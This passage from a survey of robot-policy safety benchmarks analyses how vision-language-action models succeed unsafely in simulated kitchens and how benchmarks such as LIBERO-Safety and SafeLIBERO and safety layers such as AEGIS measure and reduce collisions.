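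The way violations are counted also affects the results. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) divides violations by the number of opportunities for them, such as the number of times the robot grasps something. Its rules can also cover the order of events. For example, after touching raw food, the gripper must be sanitised before it touches a clean bowl. The study records whether each rule was broken, but not by how much. On LIBERO, more successful policies break fewer rules per opportunity, with a correlation of −0.99. In the RoboCasa-365 kitchens, the correlation is +0.66 over five policies, which is not significant. *SafeManip* and *SafeVLA-Bench* both found success to be a poor guide to safety in the kitchens. Their LIBERO results differ, perhaps because one weak policy can dominate a correlation over a handful of policies, whereas most of the 18 in *SafeVLA-Bench* have similarly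 high success rates.

These measurements also give some indication of the risk in failed episodes, which success rates don't measure. Over 18,000 episodes, Fan and colleagues found that 58% of failures break a constraint, compared with 22% of successes. These figures combine the two benchmarks. The published averages for each imply that about 56% of failures and 19% of successes are unsafe on LIBERO, compared with 57% and 46% in the kitchens, so success in the kitchens is a very weak sign of safety. Because failures are rare on LIBERO, unsafe successes outnumber unsafe failures in the pooled data by nearly two to one (3,324 to roughly 1,700).

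A policy might also look safe by doing nothing. Fan and colleagues checked for this and found that in most combinations of policy and suite, the robot touched something in every episode.

### When every policy succeeds unsafely

For each task, Fan and colleagues looked for the policy whose successes are least often unsafe. If even that policy breaks a constraint in most of its successes, the trouble may lie in the task. They did this for the 58 tasks on which at least three policies succeed. In 26 of them, no policy has a clean record, and in four, even the best policy's successes are mostly unsafe:

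- taking an object from a drawer to the counter (RoboCasa-365): 100%
- turning on the stove (LIBERO's Goal suite): 89.5%
- putting an object from the counter into a cabinet (RoboCasa-365): 76.7%
- turning on the microwave (RoboCasa-365): 57.1%

The stove task has no held object and no displacement constraint, so a success can be unsafe only through excessive force, excessive torque or the arm touching itself. No policy broke the torque limit in any episode and few arms touched themselves, so the main remaining cause is pressing on the knob with more than 200 N. For a policy that usually succeeds at the task, the task alone adds about nine points to the unsafe rate in Goal, where the average is 32%.

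There are at least three possible explanations. The simulated knob might need that much force, in which case no policy could do the task safely and the constraint should be turned off. The limit might be too strict for a contact that the task requires. Or all the policies might have learned the same rough habit, which is quite possible because they learned LIBERO from largely the same demonstrations. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, the lowest rate among the policies can't distinguish between these explanations. Scoring the human demonstrations by the same constraints would help, because a single gentle turn of the knob would prove that the task can be done safely.

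In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by building new scenes and keeping only those where they had verified a safe way to reach the goal. In one of their 97 scenes, the robot has to move a coffee can with a bottle standing on it. Under ordinary instructions, 71% of the successes by four policies were unsafe, even though every scene had a safe solution. But every scene also contains a tempting unsafe shortcut, so this figure doesn't estimate how often successes on ordinary tasks are unsafe.

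Their simulation also keeps running for five seconds after the robot reaches the goal, with the arm held still. In the 30 scenes designed for this check, about 84% of the successes left something unsafe behind, such as an object about to slide off a shelf. Fan and colleagues end each run at the moment of success, as LIBERO does, so their recordings don't include an orange that rolls off its plate a second later.

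### Training on pairs of successes

When a policy has both safe and unsafe successes, a developer can train it to prefer the safe ones. Fan and colleagues tried this with π0.5 on Spatial, running the policy eight times from each of 200 initial states. Of the 1,600 episodes, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of those successes were unsafe, nearly always because the arm had pushed another object. They then formed 607 pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe success from the same initial state. The native score can't distinguish the two episodes in a pair because both succeeded.

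The method is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique for training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Let $L_\theta(e)$ be the model's average error in reproducing the movements of episode $e$, and $L_{\text{ref}}(e)$ the same error for a frozen copy of the original model. For a safe episode $e^+$ and an unsafe one $e^-$, training minimises

$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big\{\beta\big[(L_\theta(e^+)-L_{\text{ref}}(e^+))-(L_\theta(e^-)-L_{\text{ref}}(e^-))\big]\big\}\Big)+\lambda L_\theta(e^+).$$

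The first term falls when the model improves on the safe episode relative to the unsafe one. The model could also lower this term by getting worse at both, as long as it got worse at the unsafe one faster, so the second term directly rewards it for reproducing the safe episode.

On 200 test episodes from other initial states, the safety rate rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. The three runs had safety rates of 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. In the weakest run, unsafe successes fell from 29 to 22. Methods that simply fine-tune on selected safe successes reached safety rates of 86–88%, with one run per method.

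Most of the gain comes from two tasks, in which the bowl stands on a ramekin or next to the cookie box. For the ramekin task, 19 of the 20 training states produced both safe and unsafe successes, so the task itself did not cause the unsafe ones. It is less clear whether the policy learned to avoid neighbouring objects or to repeat a slightly better sweep, because the test states come from the same ten tasks, with the bowl in the same small square.

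### Simulated forces, chosen limits and a real arm

MuJoCo computes contact once per time step, which smooths out brief impacts, and its force values depend partly on how the engine works. One stored initial state in Long already has a contact force above 200 N in the first recorded frame. On LIBERO, the typical force violation lasts a single control step, or 50 ms. Fan and colleagues therefore re-scored all episodes, counting a force violation only when the force stayed above 200 N for two steps in a row. This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. The fifteen successful LIBERO policies were then unsafe in 10–22% of episodes, and 26–46% of kitchen successes were still unsafe. One-step spikes therefore account for a considerable part of the gap between success and safety, but not all of it.

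The choice of limits matters even more. This table shows the averages over all policies, in percent, when only the limits change.

| Limits | LIBERO: safe episodes | LIBERO: unsafe share of successes | RoboCasa-365: safe episodes | RoboCasa-365: unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.1 | 19.6 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Force 100 N | 60.9 | 37.2 | 26.3 | 71.1 |
| Force 500 N | 87.0 | 10.5 | 76.8 | 25.5 |
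| Displacement 50 mm | 84.5 | 13.1 | 49.3 | 45.7 |
| Tilt 30° | 79.1 | 18.6 | 53.0 | 41.2 |
| All relaxed, torque too | 94.9 | 2.4 | 81.8 | 19.0 |

LIBERO's unsafe successes almost disappear when every limit is relaxed, so most of them consist of contacts below 500 N and shoves of less than 5 cm. Whether these count as unsafe depends on what the arm hits. A cookie box would survive them, but a full wine glass near the edge of a table might not. The kitchen result depends less on the choice of limits, with nearly a fifth of successes still unsafe under very lax ones.

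Fan and colleagues conclude that the rankings survive moderate changes of the limits. They report an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the standard ranking, but this drops to 0.75 when cases in which the new limit changed nothing are excluded. With a limit of 500 N, the safest policy changes in all five suites (a new tie for first place counts as a change). It would be unwise to use these rankings to choose between two similar policies.

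The same 200 N applies to an egg and to a cast-iron pan. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give each object limits of its own. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever the load on it exceeds what it can bear:

$$\text{damage}(t) = \Lambda\,\max\big(\text{load}(t) - \text{limit},\ 0\big),$$

where $\Lambda$ is larger for fragile things. One of their two simulators also covers heat and spilled liquid. In their test of VLAs, an episode is a safe success if it reaches the goal without a single damage event. Off the shelf, the VLA GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes and did so safely in 4%. (The text speaks of 30 episodes per task, but all the percentages fit 25.) It turned on a stove in 88% and did so safely in 8%, so two scoring methods find trouble with stove knobs, although both rely on MuJoCo's contact forces for them. The price of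 the finer scoring is that somebody has to set the parameters by hand for every object.

The best check on simulated forces would be a real arm that can measure force, but the cheap arm Fan and colleagues used for a pilot, the SO-101, can't do so reliably. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small VLA, on 200 demonstrations of putting packages into a box, and ran 40 episodes. One of them judged from video whether the target had slipped and whether anything else had moved. Of the 26 successes, 4 were unsafe because the package slipped or dropped early, though it still ended up in the box.

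So unsafe successes do occur on real hardware, but 4 in 26 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 34%. The pilot didn't measure force, so it can't confirm the simulated results on force. It also suggests that the simulation may miss slips. No policy, including SmolVLA, broke the slip constraint in any LIBERO episode, whereas the target slipped or fell in 6 of the 28 episodes in which the real arm lifted it. Part of the difference comes from the criterion, since any visible sliding counted on the real arm but only a drop of 2 cm counted in the simulator. Simulated grasps may also hold objects more securely than real ones.

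Fixed scenes can thus expose unsafe behaviour once somebody measures it. No new layout is needed to show that a policy is capable of a shove if it already shoves something in LIBERO's own scene. A low violation count is much weaker evidence of safety, because it can change even when the tasks don't. The same π0.5 model was safe in 75.5% of Spatial episodes in the main evaluation and in 85.0% in the test before preference training. Both tests used the same ten tasks, but they used different sets of the stored initial states, and one had a limit of 220 steps and the other 300.

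## Describing a scene as a range of possibilities

If the choice among nearly identical starting states can matter, the choice of scene should matter a good deal more. To work out how much, let $s$ stand for everything about a scene that could differ from one kitchen to the next, such as the plate's place, the camera's position and the light. For a given policy,

$$v(s) = P(\text{violation} \mid s)$$

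is the chance that an episode in scene $s$ breaks a safety constraint. A benchmark with one scene template estimates $v(s_0)$ for its own scene $s_0$. More episodes make the estimate more precise, but it remains an estimate for $s_0$.

Anyone deciding whether to sell the robot needs the average over the scenes in which people will use it,

$$\bar v = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[v(s)],$$

where the distribution $D$ describes how often each scene occurs. They also need to know the bad tail, which is the share of scenes where violations are more frequent than some tolerable level $\tau$:

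$$P_{s \sim D}\big(v(s) > \tau\big).$$

### A worked example

Take an invented policy that breaks a constraint in 1% of episodes in most layouts. In one layout out of ten, perhaps because the plate stands in the arm's usual path, it does so in 40% of episodes. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.049,$$

or 4.9%. A tester who picks one layout at random and runs the policy there will report about 1% nine times in ten. Running ten thousand episodes instead of a hundred only narrows the error bars around 1%. The tenth time, the tester will report about 40%, and no single layout ever gives 4.9%.

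The odds are probably worse in practice, because benchmark designers test in the layout used for the demonstrations rather than a random one, and the people who recorded those demonstrations avoided the plate.

Suppose instead that the tester draws $m$ layouts from $D$ and runs $n$ episodes in each. The variance of the measured violation rate is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_D[v(s)]}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[v(s)(1-v(s))]}{mn}.$$

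The first term comes from differences between layouts, and only more layouts can shrink it. The second comes from chance within a layout and shrinks with the total number of episodes. For the invented policy, the two numerators are 0.0137 and 0.0329. The table shows what happens when the tester divides the same 1,000 episodes among layouts in different ways.

| Layouts | Episodes in each | Standard error, in percentage points |
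|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 |

Running 100 episodes, each in a new layout, would give a standard error of 2.2 points, lower than any number of episodes in a single layout could give.

The average isn't enough on its own, though. A household robot mostly works in one kitchen, and if the layout doesn't change, no household experiences a rate of 4.9%. Nine out of ten households see a violation in 1% of episodes, and the tenth sees one in 40%. With $\tau$ at 5%, the bad tail is 10%, which accounts for that tenth household.

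Both quantities also depend on $D$, which nobody knows for real kitchens. If the bad layouts made up 30% of homes instead of 10%, the same policy would average 12.7%. Fei and colleagues write success on LIBERO-Plus as a probability conditional on which change the tester applied. A benchmark can measure these conditional rates, but turning them into a figure for deployment also requires weights for how often each change occurs. The weights in LIBERO-Plus come from balancing the test set, not from data on real kitchens.

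### Four parts of a task

*LIBERO-Safety*, a benchmark from the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2026, builds its scenes from ranges and checks constraints in them. It therefore addresses both defects of LIBERO at once. It defines a task by four things, which one can write as

$$(G,\; C,\; D_0,\; E).$$

$G$ is the goal, a formula of the same kind as in LIBERO. $C$ is the set of safety constraints, $D_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $E$ contains the environment parameters, such as camera position and lighting. A LIBERO task has a goal, a narrow $D_0$ and a fixed $E$, but no $C$.

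Some tests of language-model planners already separate the goal from the safety constraints. These planners choose steps such as "open the cabinet" and leave the movements to ready-made routines. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) specifies when each safety condition must hold. For example, a plate must be clean before the apple goes on it, and the stove must be off after the cooking. An ordinary goal check covers only the final state, so it would miss a robot that puts the apple on a dirty plate and wipes up afterwards.

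LIBERO-Safety writes its tasks in UBDDL, the Unified Behavior Domain Definition Language. UBDDL keeps BDDL's objects, starting conditions and goal formula, and adds blocks for much of what LIBERO handles in fixed code. The table goes through the added lines of one example file, slightly shortened. The file's scene contains a bowl, a bottle of perfume and a hand holding a bottle of black pepper.

| Line | What it does |
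|---|---|
| `(:robot_init_state 255)` | starts the arm in pose 255 of a stored list of 500 |
| `(:cam_view (:vertical 0) (:horizon 0) …)` | leaves the main camera in its usual place |
| `(:noise (:gaussian 0) (:fog 0) …)` | leaves the camera images clean |
| `(:scene_xml …)` | names the file with the surroundings |
| `(:motion_type linear)` | lets the hand with the pepper bottle move along a line |
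| `(:motion_travel_dist 0)` | sets the length of that movement to zero, so the hand stays still |
| `(:z_offset 0.2)` | raises the hand by 0.2, presumably metres |
| `(CheckGripperForce left_hand_1)` | limits how hard the gripper may press on a hand |
| `(CheckRobotContact bottle_of_perfume_1)` | forbids the robot to touch the perfume |
| `(CheckContact akita_black_bowl_1 …)` | forbids the bowl to touch the perfume |

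Nearly every setting here is zero, so apart from the arm's pose, this is the standard view of a scene that includes a hand. A single file like this mostly fixes one point in the range, although the simulator draws materials and lighting at random when it sets up a scene. Covering the range requires many files with different values.

### What each block can vary

The noise block degrades the camera images with Gaussian blur, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of a glass screen. (The file also has a "pepper" setting, presumably for random specks, where the written description of the language has motion blur.)

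The camera block includes two kinds of movement. An orbit swings the camera around the workspace by a vertical and a horizontal angle and turns it accordingly, as if someone had mounted it on a different wall. A rotation on the spot pans or tilts the camera without moving it, as a loose bracket might. Both change the camera extrinsics (its position and orientation relative to the robot). The lens properties stay constant in the published tests, so a failure under a new viewpoint can't come from a different lens.

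The simulator gives surfaces in the surroundings random textures and shininess, and varies the colour and strength of several lights. It also varies friction, so the same nudge can push an object further on a more slippery table. If a policy fails more often with new materials, the cause could be the unfamiliar appearance or the changed friction, and the tester would have to vary them separately to tell which.

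The 500 starting poses are sets of joint angles, and varying them penalises replayed movements, as the new starting poses in LIBERO-Plus do.

Unlike LIBERO, LIBERO-Safety includes moving objects. Objects in linear motion go back and forth between their start $p_0$ and the point $p_0 + d\,\hat v$, where $d$ is the distance and $\hat v$ the direction. Objects in circular motion travel at constant speed around a fixed point. For the hands, LIBERO-Safety combines a model of hand shapes with a program that generates plausible grasps. Every motion follows a schedule that doesn't depend on the robot. A real person might snatch their hand away or reach for the same bowl, but this kind of test includes neither.

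### What counts as a violation

The constraint block checks contact and force. For contact, the physics engine keeps a list of all pairs of surfaces that currently touch, and a forbidden pair on that list is an immediate violation. For force, the simulator measures the contact force perpendicular to the surface on each of the gripper's two sides and compares the larger value with a limit. When a fingertip drags across the back of a hand, the force check therefore counts the pressure but ignores the sideways pull.

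The checks apply to named objects. In the drawer task, a tester could protect the plate by adding `(CheckRobotContact plate_1)` and a line that forbids the bowl from touching it. Fan and colleagues' displacement constraint, by contrast, covers every object except the target unless a task's tags switch it off. Naming objects specifies more precisely what matters, but whoever writes the task has to think of everything the arm might hit.

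LIBERO-Safety ends an episode at the first violation and records a failure. Its success rate is therefore the safe success rate:

$$P(\text{goal reached and no constraint broken before}).$$

Someone who ranks policies by it will never reward one for reaching the goal through broken glass.

Ending an episode at a collision hides unsafe successes. If the arm brushes the perfume bottle and would have delivered the bowl two seconds later, the record shows only a collision. Nobody can then work out the native success rate, tell a light touch from a blow that would have sent the bottle across the room, or know whether the policy would have backed off after the contact or kept going.

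A separate collision rate measures the share of episodes that ended in a forbidden contact, since a robot can also fail without causing one. *LIBERO-Safety* includes examples of such failures, in which the arm hesitates until time runs out or gets stuck in an awkward posture. A policy that hardly moves would have a very low collision rate and a success rate near zero, so the two rates need to be read together.

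Two further measures describe how well the arm moves. One is the time an episode takes. The other is a measure of smoothness,

$$-\ln\frac{J\,T^3}{v^2}, \qquad J = \int_0^T |j(t)|^2\,dt,$$

where $T$ is the duration, $v$ the highest speed and $j$ the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A jerky path gives a more negative value. Smoothness is only loosely related to safety, since an arm can also knock over a glass in one smooth sweep.

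### Seventy-five tasks and their training data

LIBERO-Safety has 7,603 scenes, 953 objects and 75 tasks. The tasks form five suites with three levels each, so every level of a suite has five tasks. Four of the suites involve movement:

| Suite | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object at a suitable place | objects in their usual poses | objects shifted across the table | objects in unfamiliar orientations |
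| Working with a person | a standard arrangement | person and objects shifted | instructions reworded |
| Avoiding obstacles on the table | familiar obstacles, standing still | moving obstacles | obstacles of unfamiliar shape, standing still |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | still hand | moving hand | unfamiliar hand poses and held objects |

The fifth suite shows a model a still image and a possibly dangerous instruction, and counts how often it refuses.

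The levels don't form a single scale of difficulty. On the table, obstacles move at level 1 but stand still again at level 2, where only their shape is new. In the suite with a person, level 2 changes the sentence but not the geometry. A drop in performance from level 1 to level 2 therefore means something different in each suite.

For training, LIBERO-Safety provides 19,664 demonstrations, none of which contains a collision. People recorded LIBERO's demonstrations by steering the arm, which would take too long for so many scenes. Here, a person marks only a few poses of the hand for each task, relative to the object: just before the grasp, at the grasp, just before the release and at the release. Each pose comes in several variants. The program then

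- draws a scene and converts the marked poses to the robot's position in it,
- picks one variant at random for each stage,
- and has CuRobo, a motion planner, compute a complete path around the obstacles.

The planner uses the exact positions of all obstacles, which the policy later has to infer from images. Someone then checks that the resulting path does the task and breaks no constraint, but doesn't edit it.

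This is domain randomisation, which means varying scenes at random when generating training data, and it removes the main reason replay works in LIBERO. When the obstacle is in a different place in each demonstration, the planner's path bends differently each time. A policy that repeats one curve then has a larger training error than one that locates the obstacle. The marked poses still reflect some habits of the person who chose them. Also, because all demonstrations are safe, none shows a near miss or a recovery.

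The training data cover levels 0 and 1 of the four movement suites, for a total of 40 tasks with about 490 demonstrations each. LIBERO was released with 50 per task, and later filtered versions keep a little over 40. The training data exclude level 2 and the whole suite of dangerous instructions. "Unseen" at level 2 therefore means unseen during this fine-tuning. A model's much larger pretraining data may well have included similar bottles or hands.

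So a test at level 0 or 1 measures how a policy does in the kinds of scenes it trained on, while level 2 goes out of distribution in one chosen respect. Both are useful, but neither measures the average over $D$. The levels contribute equal numbers of tasks by design, whereas real homes presumably contain far more familiar bottles than strange ones.

### Is the charge of rigidity fair?

LIBERO-Safety argues that a new benchmark is needed because existing ones "rely on rigid scene templates", but it cites only LIBERO for this claim. The criticism is true of LIBERO, as the 5 cm square and the motionless camera show. It is too broad as a description of the field in 2026, and LIBERO-Safety's own comparison table lists several later benchmarks as including perturbations.

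LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus already varied scenes in 2025. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, count LIBERO-X, VLA-Arena, COLOSSEUM and VLATest among the other benchmarks that vary layouts, appearance, viewpoints or wording. VLA-Arena also has a constraint language of its own. SafeLIBERO adds an obstacle to four tasks from each LIBERO suite, at two levels of interference. The *SafeLIBERO Benchmark Overview* gives the reason that objects in the original scenes rarely collide with the arm. (Fan and colleagues' recordings suggest that shoves are fairly common there, so "rarely" may hold only for things that stand well away from the target.)

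A narrower version of the complaint still holds. Many of the benchmarks that vary scenes measure only whether the robot succeeded, while Fan and colleagues measured harm in detail but used LIBERO's original scenes. *LIBERO-Safety* claims as its contribution a single benchmark that combines visual changes, moving objects, physical constraints, dangerous instructions and people nearby. This is a smaller contribution than replacing a field of rigid templates would be.

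Xiao and colleagues make the more specific criticism that most benchmarks change one thing at a time or keep the scene static during an episode. Their mean robustness score over 12 VLAs fell from 16.5 with changes from one category to 2.9 with changes from three. The exact drop depends on which combinations they chose to test, but it agrees with what Fei and colleagues found for pairs of changes.

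Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Six aspects of a scene with five settings each already give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. Xiao and colleagues measure each change separately and then select a few representative combinations. Anyone who mainly wants the average can test randomly drawn scenes instead. The standard error of an average over independent draws depends on the number of draws and how much the results vary, not on how many aspects of the scene vary at once. A few hundred random scenes can therefore estimate the average over all 15,625 combinations reasonably well, although they provide little information about any particular one.

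LIBERO-Safety's language allows such joint draws, but its main tests may not use the full range. π0.5 scores 58.0% in the main tests with still obstacles on the table. This equals its baseline score in a separate experiment that adds noise, camera shifts and other changes to the same tasks, so the main tests at this level most likely ran without those changes.

### A fixed sample and a fixed template

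Although LIBERO-Safety describes scenes as ranges, it tests every policy from the same pre-recorded starting states, as LIBERO does. The stated reason is reproducibility, and fixed states also keep comparisons between policies fair in both benchmarks. Each task gets ten episodes, so one level of a suite gets 50, and the published figures average over three random seeds.

RLinf's version of the LIBERO test identifies each episode by two numbers, one for the task and one for the stored state, and a list of LIBERO-Safety's episodes could look much the same. Whether such a list has the same defect as a fixed scene depends on where the stored states come from. LIBERO's states for the drawer task lie within a few centimetres of one another, so using a thousand times as many would only bring the result closer to $v(s_0)$. If the states are drawn from a wide range, a longer list brings the result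 closer to the average over that range.

| Test | What more states bring it closer to | Same problems for every policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, as in LIBERO | the violation rate in one scene | yes |
| Fixed sample from a wide range, as in LIBERO-Safety | the average over the range | yes |
| Fresh draws for each test | the average over the range | no |

A fixed sample can still miss the dangerous layouts by chance. In the invented example, ten random layouts have a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of all missing the bad tenth of the range. Fifty layouts would almost certainly include some of it, but if only 1% of the range were dangerous, fifty would still have a 61% chance of missing it entirely.

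Once the list is final, everyone who runs the benchmark misses the same layouts that chance left out, so agreement between laboratories is no evidence that those layouts are safe. Averaging over seeds doesn't help either. LIBERO-Safety's standard deviations measure how much results vary between runs on the same states, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of states.

The 7,603 scenes don't remove this uncertainty from the scores, because sixty tasks with ten episodes each can contain at most 600 different starting states. The collection's size matters mostly for training and for testers who want to draw their own larger sample.

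Developers can also overfit a policy to a fixed sample. If they keep adjusting it until it does well on the same fifty layouts, its score on them no longer represents its performance across the range. If the ranges are public, anyone can fix this by drawing fifty new layouts. This wouldn't help with a template, because new draws from a 5 cm square are nearly the same as the old ones.

*LIBERO-Infinity* (Elmaaroufi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2026) draws a new scene at every reset instead of loading a stored state. Its software turns any LIBERO task file into a program in Scenic, a language for writing probability distributions over scenes. Objects can start anywhere within the arm's reach, the camera shifts by up to 10 cm and tilts by up to 15°, and the program can add one to five extra objects. If a draw violates a condition, the program discards it and draws again. With scenes sampled this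 way, the success rate approaches what Elmaaroufi and colleagues call "a true population statistic".

The program that defines this population requires objects to be more than 10 cm apart and extra objects to be placed away from those the task needs. This prevents objects from overlapping at the start, but it also excludes crowded tables, where an arm is most likely to hit something. The software records only success and failure, so it can't report a violation rate. Even if somebody added contact checks, the average would leave out many of the worst cases.

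Elmaaroufi and colleagues also provide a search that concentrates on scenes where the policy fails. Each round draws new scenes similar to those in the worst episodes so far. This is a good way to find bad layouts, which may take a long time with random draws. But the share of failures in the search doesn't estimate the average or the size of the tail, because the search draws bad scenes more often than they occur. If it finds a layout where the arm hits the plate every time, the tester still needs random draws to learn whether such layouts occur in one kitchen in ten or one in ten thousand.

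## Changed layouts and obstacles

Of everything that differs between one kitchen and the next, the layout bears most directly on collisions. Let $A(t)$ be the space that the arm and anything in its grip take up at time $t$, and let $O(s)$ be the space that the objects it shouldn't touch take up in scene $s$. An episode is free of collisions if

$$A(t) \cap O(s) = \varnothing \quad \text{at every time } t.$$

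New lighting doesn't change $O(s)$, so it can cause a collision only by changing the policy's output and therefore the arm's path. Moving a plate does change $O(s)$, so the arm may hit the plate even if it follows its old path. Replaying the same movements regardless of the image makes a policy robust to lighting changes but dangerous in a new layout.

Layouts can change in several ways, and a replayed movement fares differently under each.

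| Change | What a replayed movement does | What the policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Target moved | closes the gripper on air, or on whatever stands there now | to locate the target |
| Distractor added away from the path | succeeds | to fetch the right object |
| Obstacle near the target | brings the hand down on the obstacle | another angle of approach |
| Obstacle on the path | drives the arm or its load into the obstacle | a detour |
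| Moving obstacle | hits or misses, depending on the timing | fresh observations and a quick response |
| Obstacle of unfamiliar shape | the same as with a familiar one in that place | to judge the extent of a new object |

### Ignoring an object and avoiding it

LIBERO-Plus covers the first two rows of the table. In its 1,525 layout tasks, Fei and colleagues either add objects from a set of 416 or shift and turn the target. OpenVLA succeeds in 28.5% of these tasks, UniVLA in 31.9%, π0 in 68.9% and OpenVLA-OFT in 74.2%. When Fei and colleagues separated the two kinds of change, π0, π0-FAST, UniVLA and two other models lost little from added objects but a lot from moved targets. (For UniVLA this is hard to square with its overall score, which was 34.3% before the easy tasks were removed, unless well over half of the layout tasks moved the target.)

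Fei and colleagues take the small drop in success when objects are added as a sign that these models focus on the target. A replayed movement would produce the same result if the new objects were out of the arm's path or moved when pushed. LIBERO-Plus measures only success, so its scores don't distinguish a policy that steers around an added cup from one that knocks it over and still completes the task. A distractor test also rewards a policy for ignoring objects, even though an arm has to take account of obstacles to avoid them.

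The extra training data for LIBERO-Plus have a similar weakness. To make demonstrations with added objects, Fei and colleagues ran LIBERO's recorded movements in the new scenes and kept the 2,400 runs that succeeded. They left out scenes with moved targets because automatically generated movements were too unreliable in them. Every layout demonstration therefore replays an old path, and because the filter checks for success but not contact, some may show the arm shoving a new object aside. After fine-tuning on the whole enlarged dataset, which includes these demonstrations, OpenVLA-OFT had a layout score of 77.6%, compared with 68.7% for a version trained on LIBERO's four suites together.

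### Sixteen tasks with something in the way

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeLIBERO, which puts everyday objects such as a wine bottle in the arm's way in 16 LIBERO tasks. At Level I the obstacle stands near the target, and at Level II it blocks the path. Each task has 50 episodes per level, with varied object positions, for 1,600 in total. Episodes continue after a collision, so SafeLIBERO gives both a native success rate and the share of episodes without a collision.

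The table gives both in percent. In the two right-hand columns, the policy can shift the hand but not turn it, because most of these tasks need only a grasp from above. The last row adds a safety layer called AEGIS, which corrects the policy's movements.

| Policy | No collision | Success | No collision, hand can't turn | Success, hand can't turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 11.3 | 26.2 | 15.1 | 22.8 |
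| π0.5 | 17.1 | 57.8 | 18.7 | 50.9 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9 | 67.5 | 77.9 | 68.1 |

(Hu and colleagues print 5.7% as OpenVLA-OFT's first figure, but the average of its four suites is 11.3%.)

π0.5, which succeeds in about 97% of ordinary LIBERO episodes, hits something in 83% of these. The two rates also give a lower bound for unsafe successes. Only 17.1% of episodes had no collision, so at most 17.1% can have been safe successes. The other 40.7 percentage points of its success rate must come from episodes with a collision, which makes at least seven out of ten successes unsafe.

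The results for single tasks show this more plainly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) report on a task in which the robot has to fetch a bowl from between a plate and a ramekin. With an obstacle on the path, π0.5 collided in all 50 episodes and still succeeded in 29. They also say that the simulator detects collisions from the objects' final positions. A light touch that leaves the obstacle standing in place would go uncounted, so contact could be more common than the collision counts show.

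Obstacles near the target cause more collisions and task failures than obstacles on the path. With a hand that can't turn, π0.5 avoids a collision in 12.4% of episodes and succeeds in 46.0% when the obstacle is near the target (Level I), compared with 25.0% and 55.8% when it is on the path (Level II). One possible reason is that the arm sometimes passes above an obstacle on the path but always has to come down beside one next to the target. The hand is also bulky, and Hu and colleagues model it as an ellipsoid that extends up to 12 cm from its centre.

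### How AEGIS corrects a movement

AEGIS leaves the policy as it is and changes a movement only when the hand would get too close to an obstacle. It first has to find the obstacle:

- A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the main camera's image and names the one object most likely to be in the way.
- An object detector finds the named object in the image.
- Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space.
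- The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the cloud's centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.

Let $h$ be the distance between the obstacle's ellipsoid and the hand's. At each step, AEGIS picks the movement $u$ that is closest to the policy's own movement $u_{\text{VLA}}$ and still obeys a limit on how fast the gap may close:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -10\,h.$$

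The smaller the gap, the more slowly the condition allows it to shrink. If the condition always holds, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-10t}$, so a gap that starts positive never reaches zero. Control engineers call such an $h$ a control barrier function. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids completely enclose both. Their cleaning step can violate this condition, because the outermost 20% of points it discards may include the neck of the bottle as well as measurement errors. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to underestimating an obstacle's size, misidentifying it or locating it in the wrong place. The layer protects only the hand, so the robot's elbow can still hit something.

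AEGIS clearly increases the share of episodes that succeed without a collision, although the published rates only give a range for that share. With AEGIS, 68.9% of episodes are free of collisions and 67.5% succeed, so between 36.4% and 67.5% do both, compared with at most 17.1% without the layer. The success rate rises in three of the four suites because the arm has fewer toppled objects to deal with when it avoids collisions.

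In Long, however, success falls from 54.3% to 46.3%. A detour can lift the arm to a height that rarely occurs in the training data, and from there the policy may behave erratically and never return to the task. A policy that has learned only a narrow range of movements won't necessarily work outside that range, even if it was moved there for safety.

### When the simulator supplies the positions

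English and colleagues try to avoid late swerves of this kind. π0.5 generates ten movements at a time by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten rounds. After each round, their method calculates where the hand would go. If any of the ten movements would bring the hand too close to an obstacle, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents this, and π0.5 continues refining from the corrected version. The detour can therefore begin earlier, and the model has a chance to fit the rest of the movement to it.

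On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues' method avoids collisions in 82.8% of episodes and succeeds in 81.6%, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On the Long suite, it succeeds in 76.75% of episodes, compared with 43.75% for AEGIS. But their method reads the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS has to find them from images and depth. English and colleagues say they did this to isolate the control problem from perception. That is a sensible way to study control, but it removes the uncertainty a robot would face in an unfamiliar kitchen and makes the comparison with AEGIS lopsided.

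The time limits also seem to differ. Object suite episodes last 306 steps on average with the new method, but Hu and colleagues stopped every Object episode at 300. Some of the new method's extra successes may have come after step 300, when AEGIS would already have been stopped.

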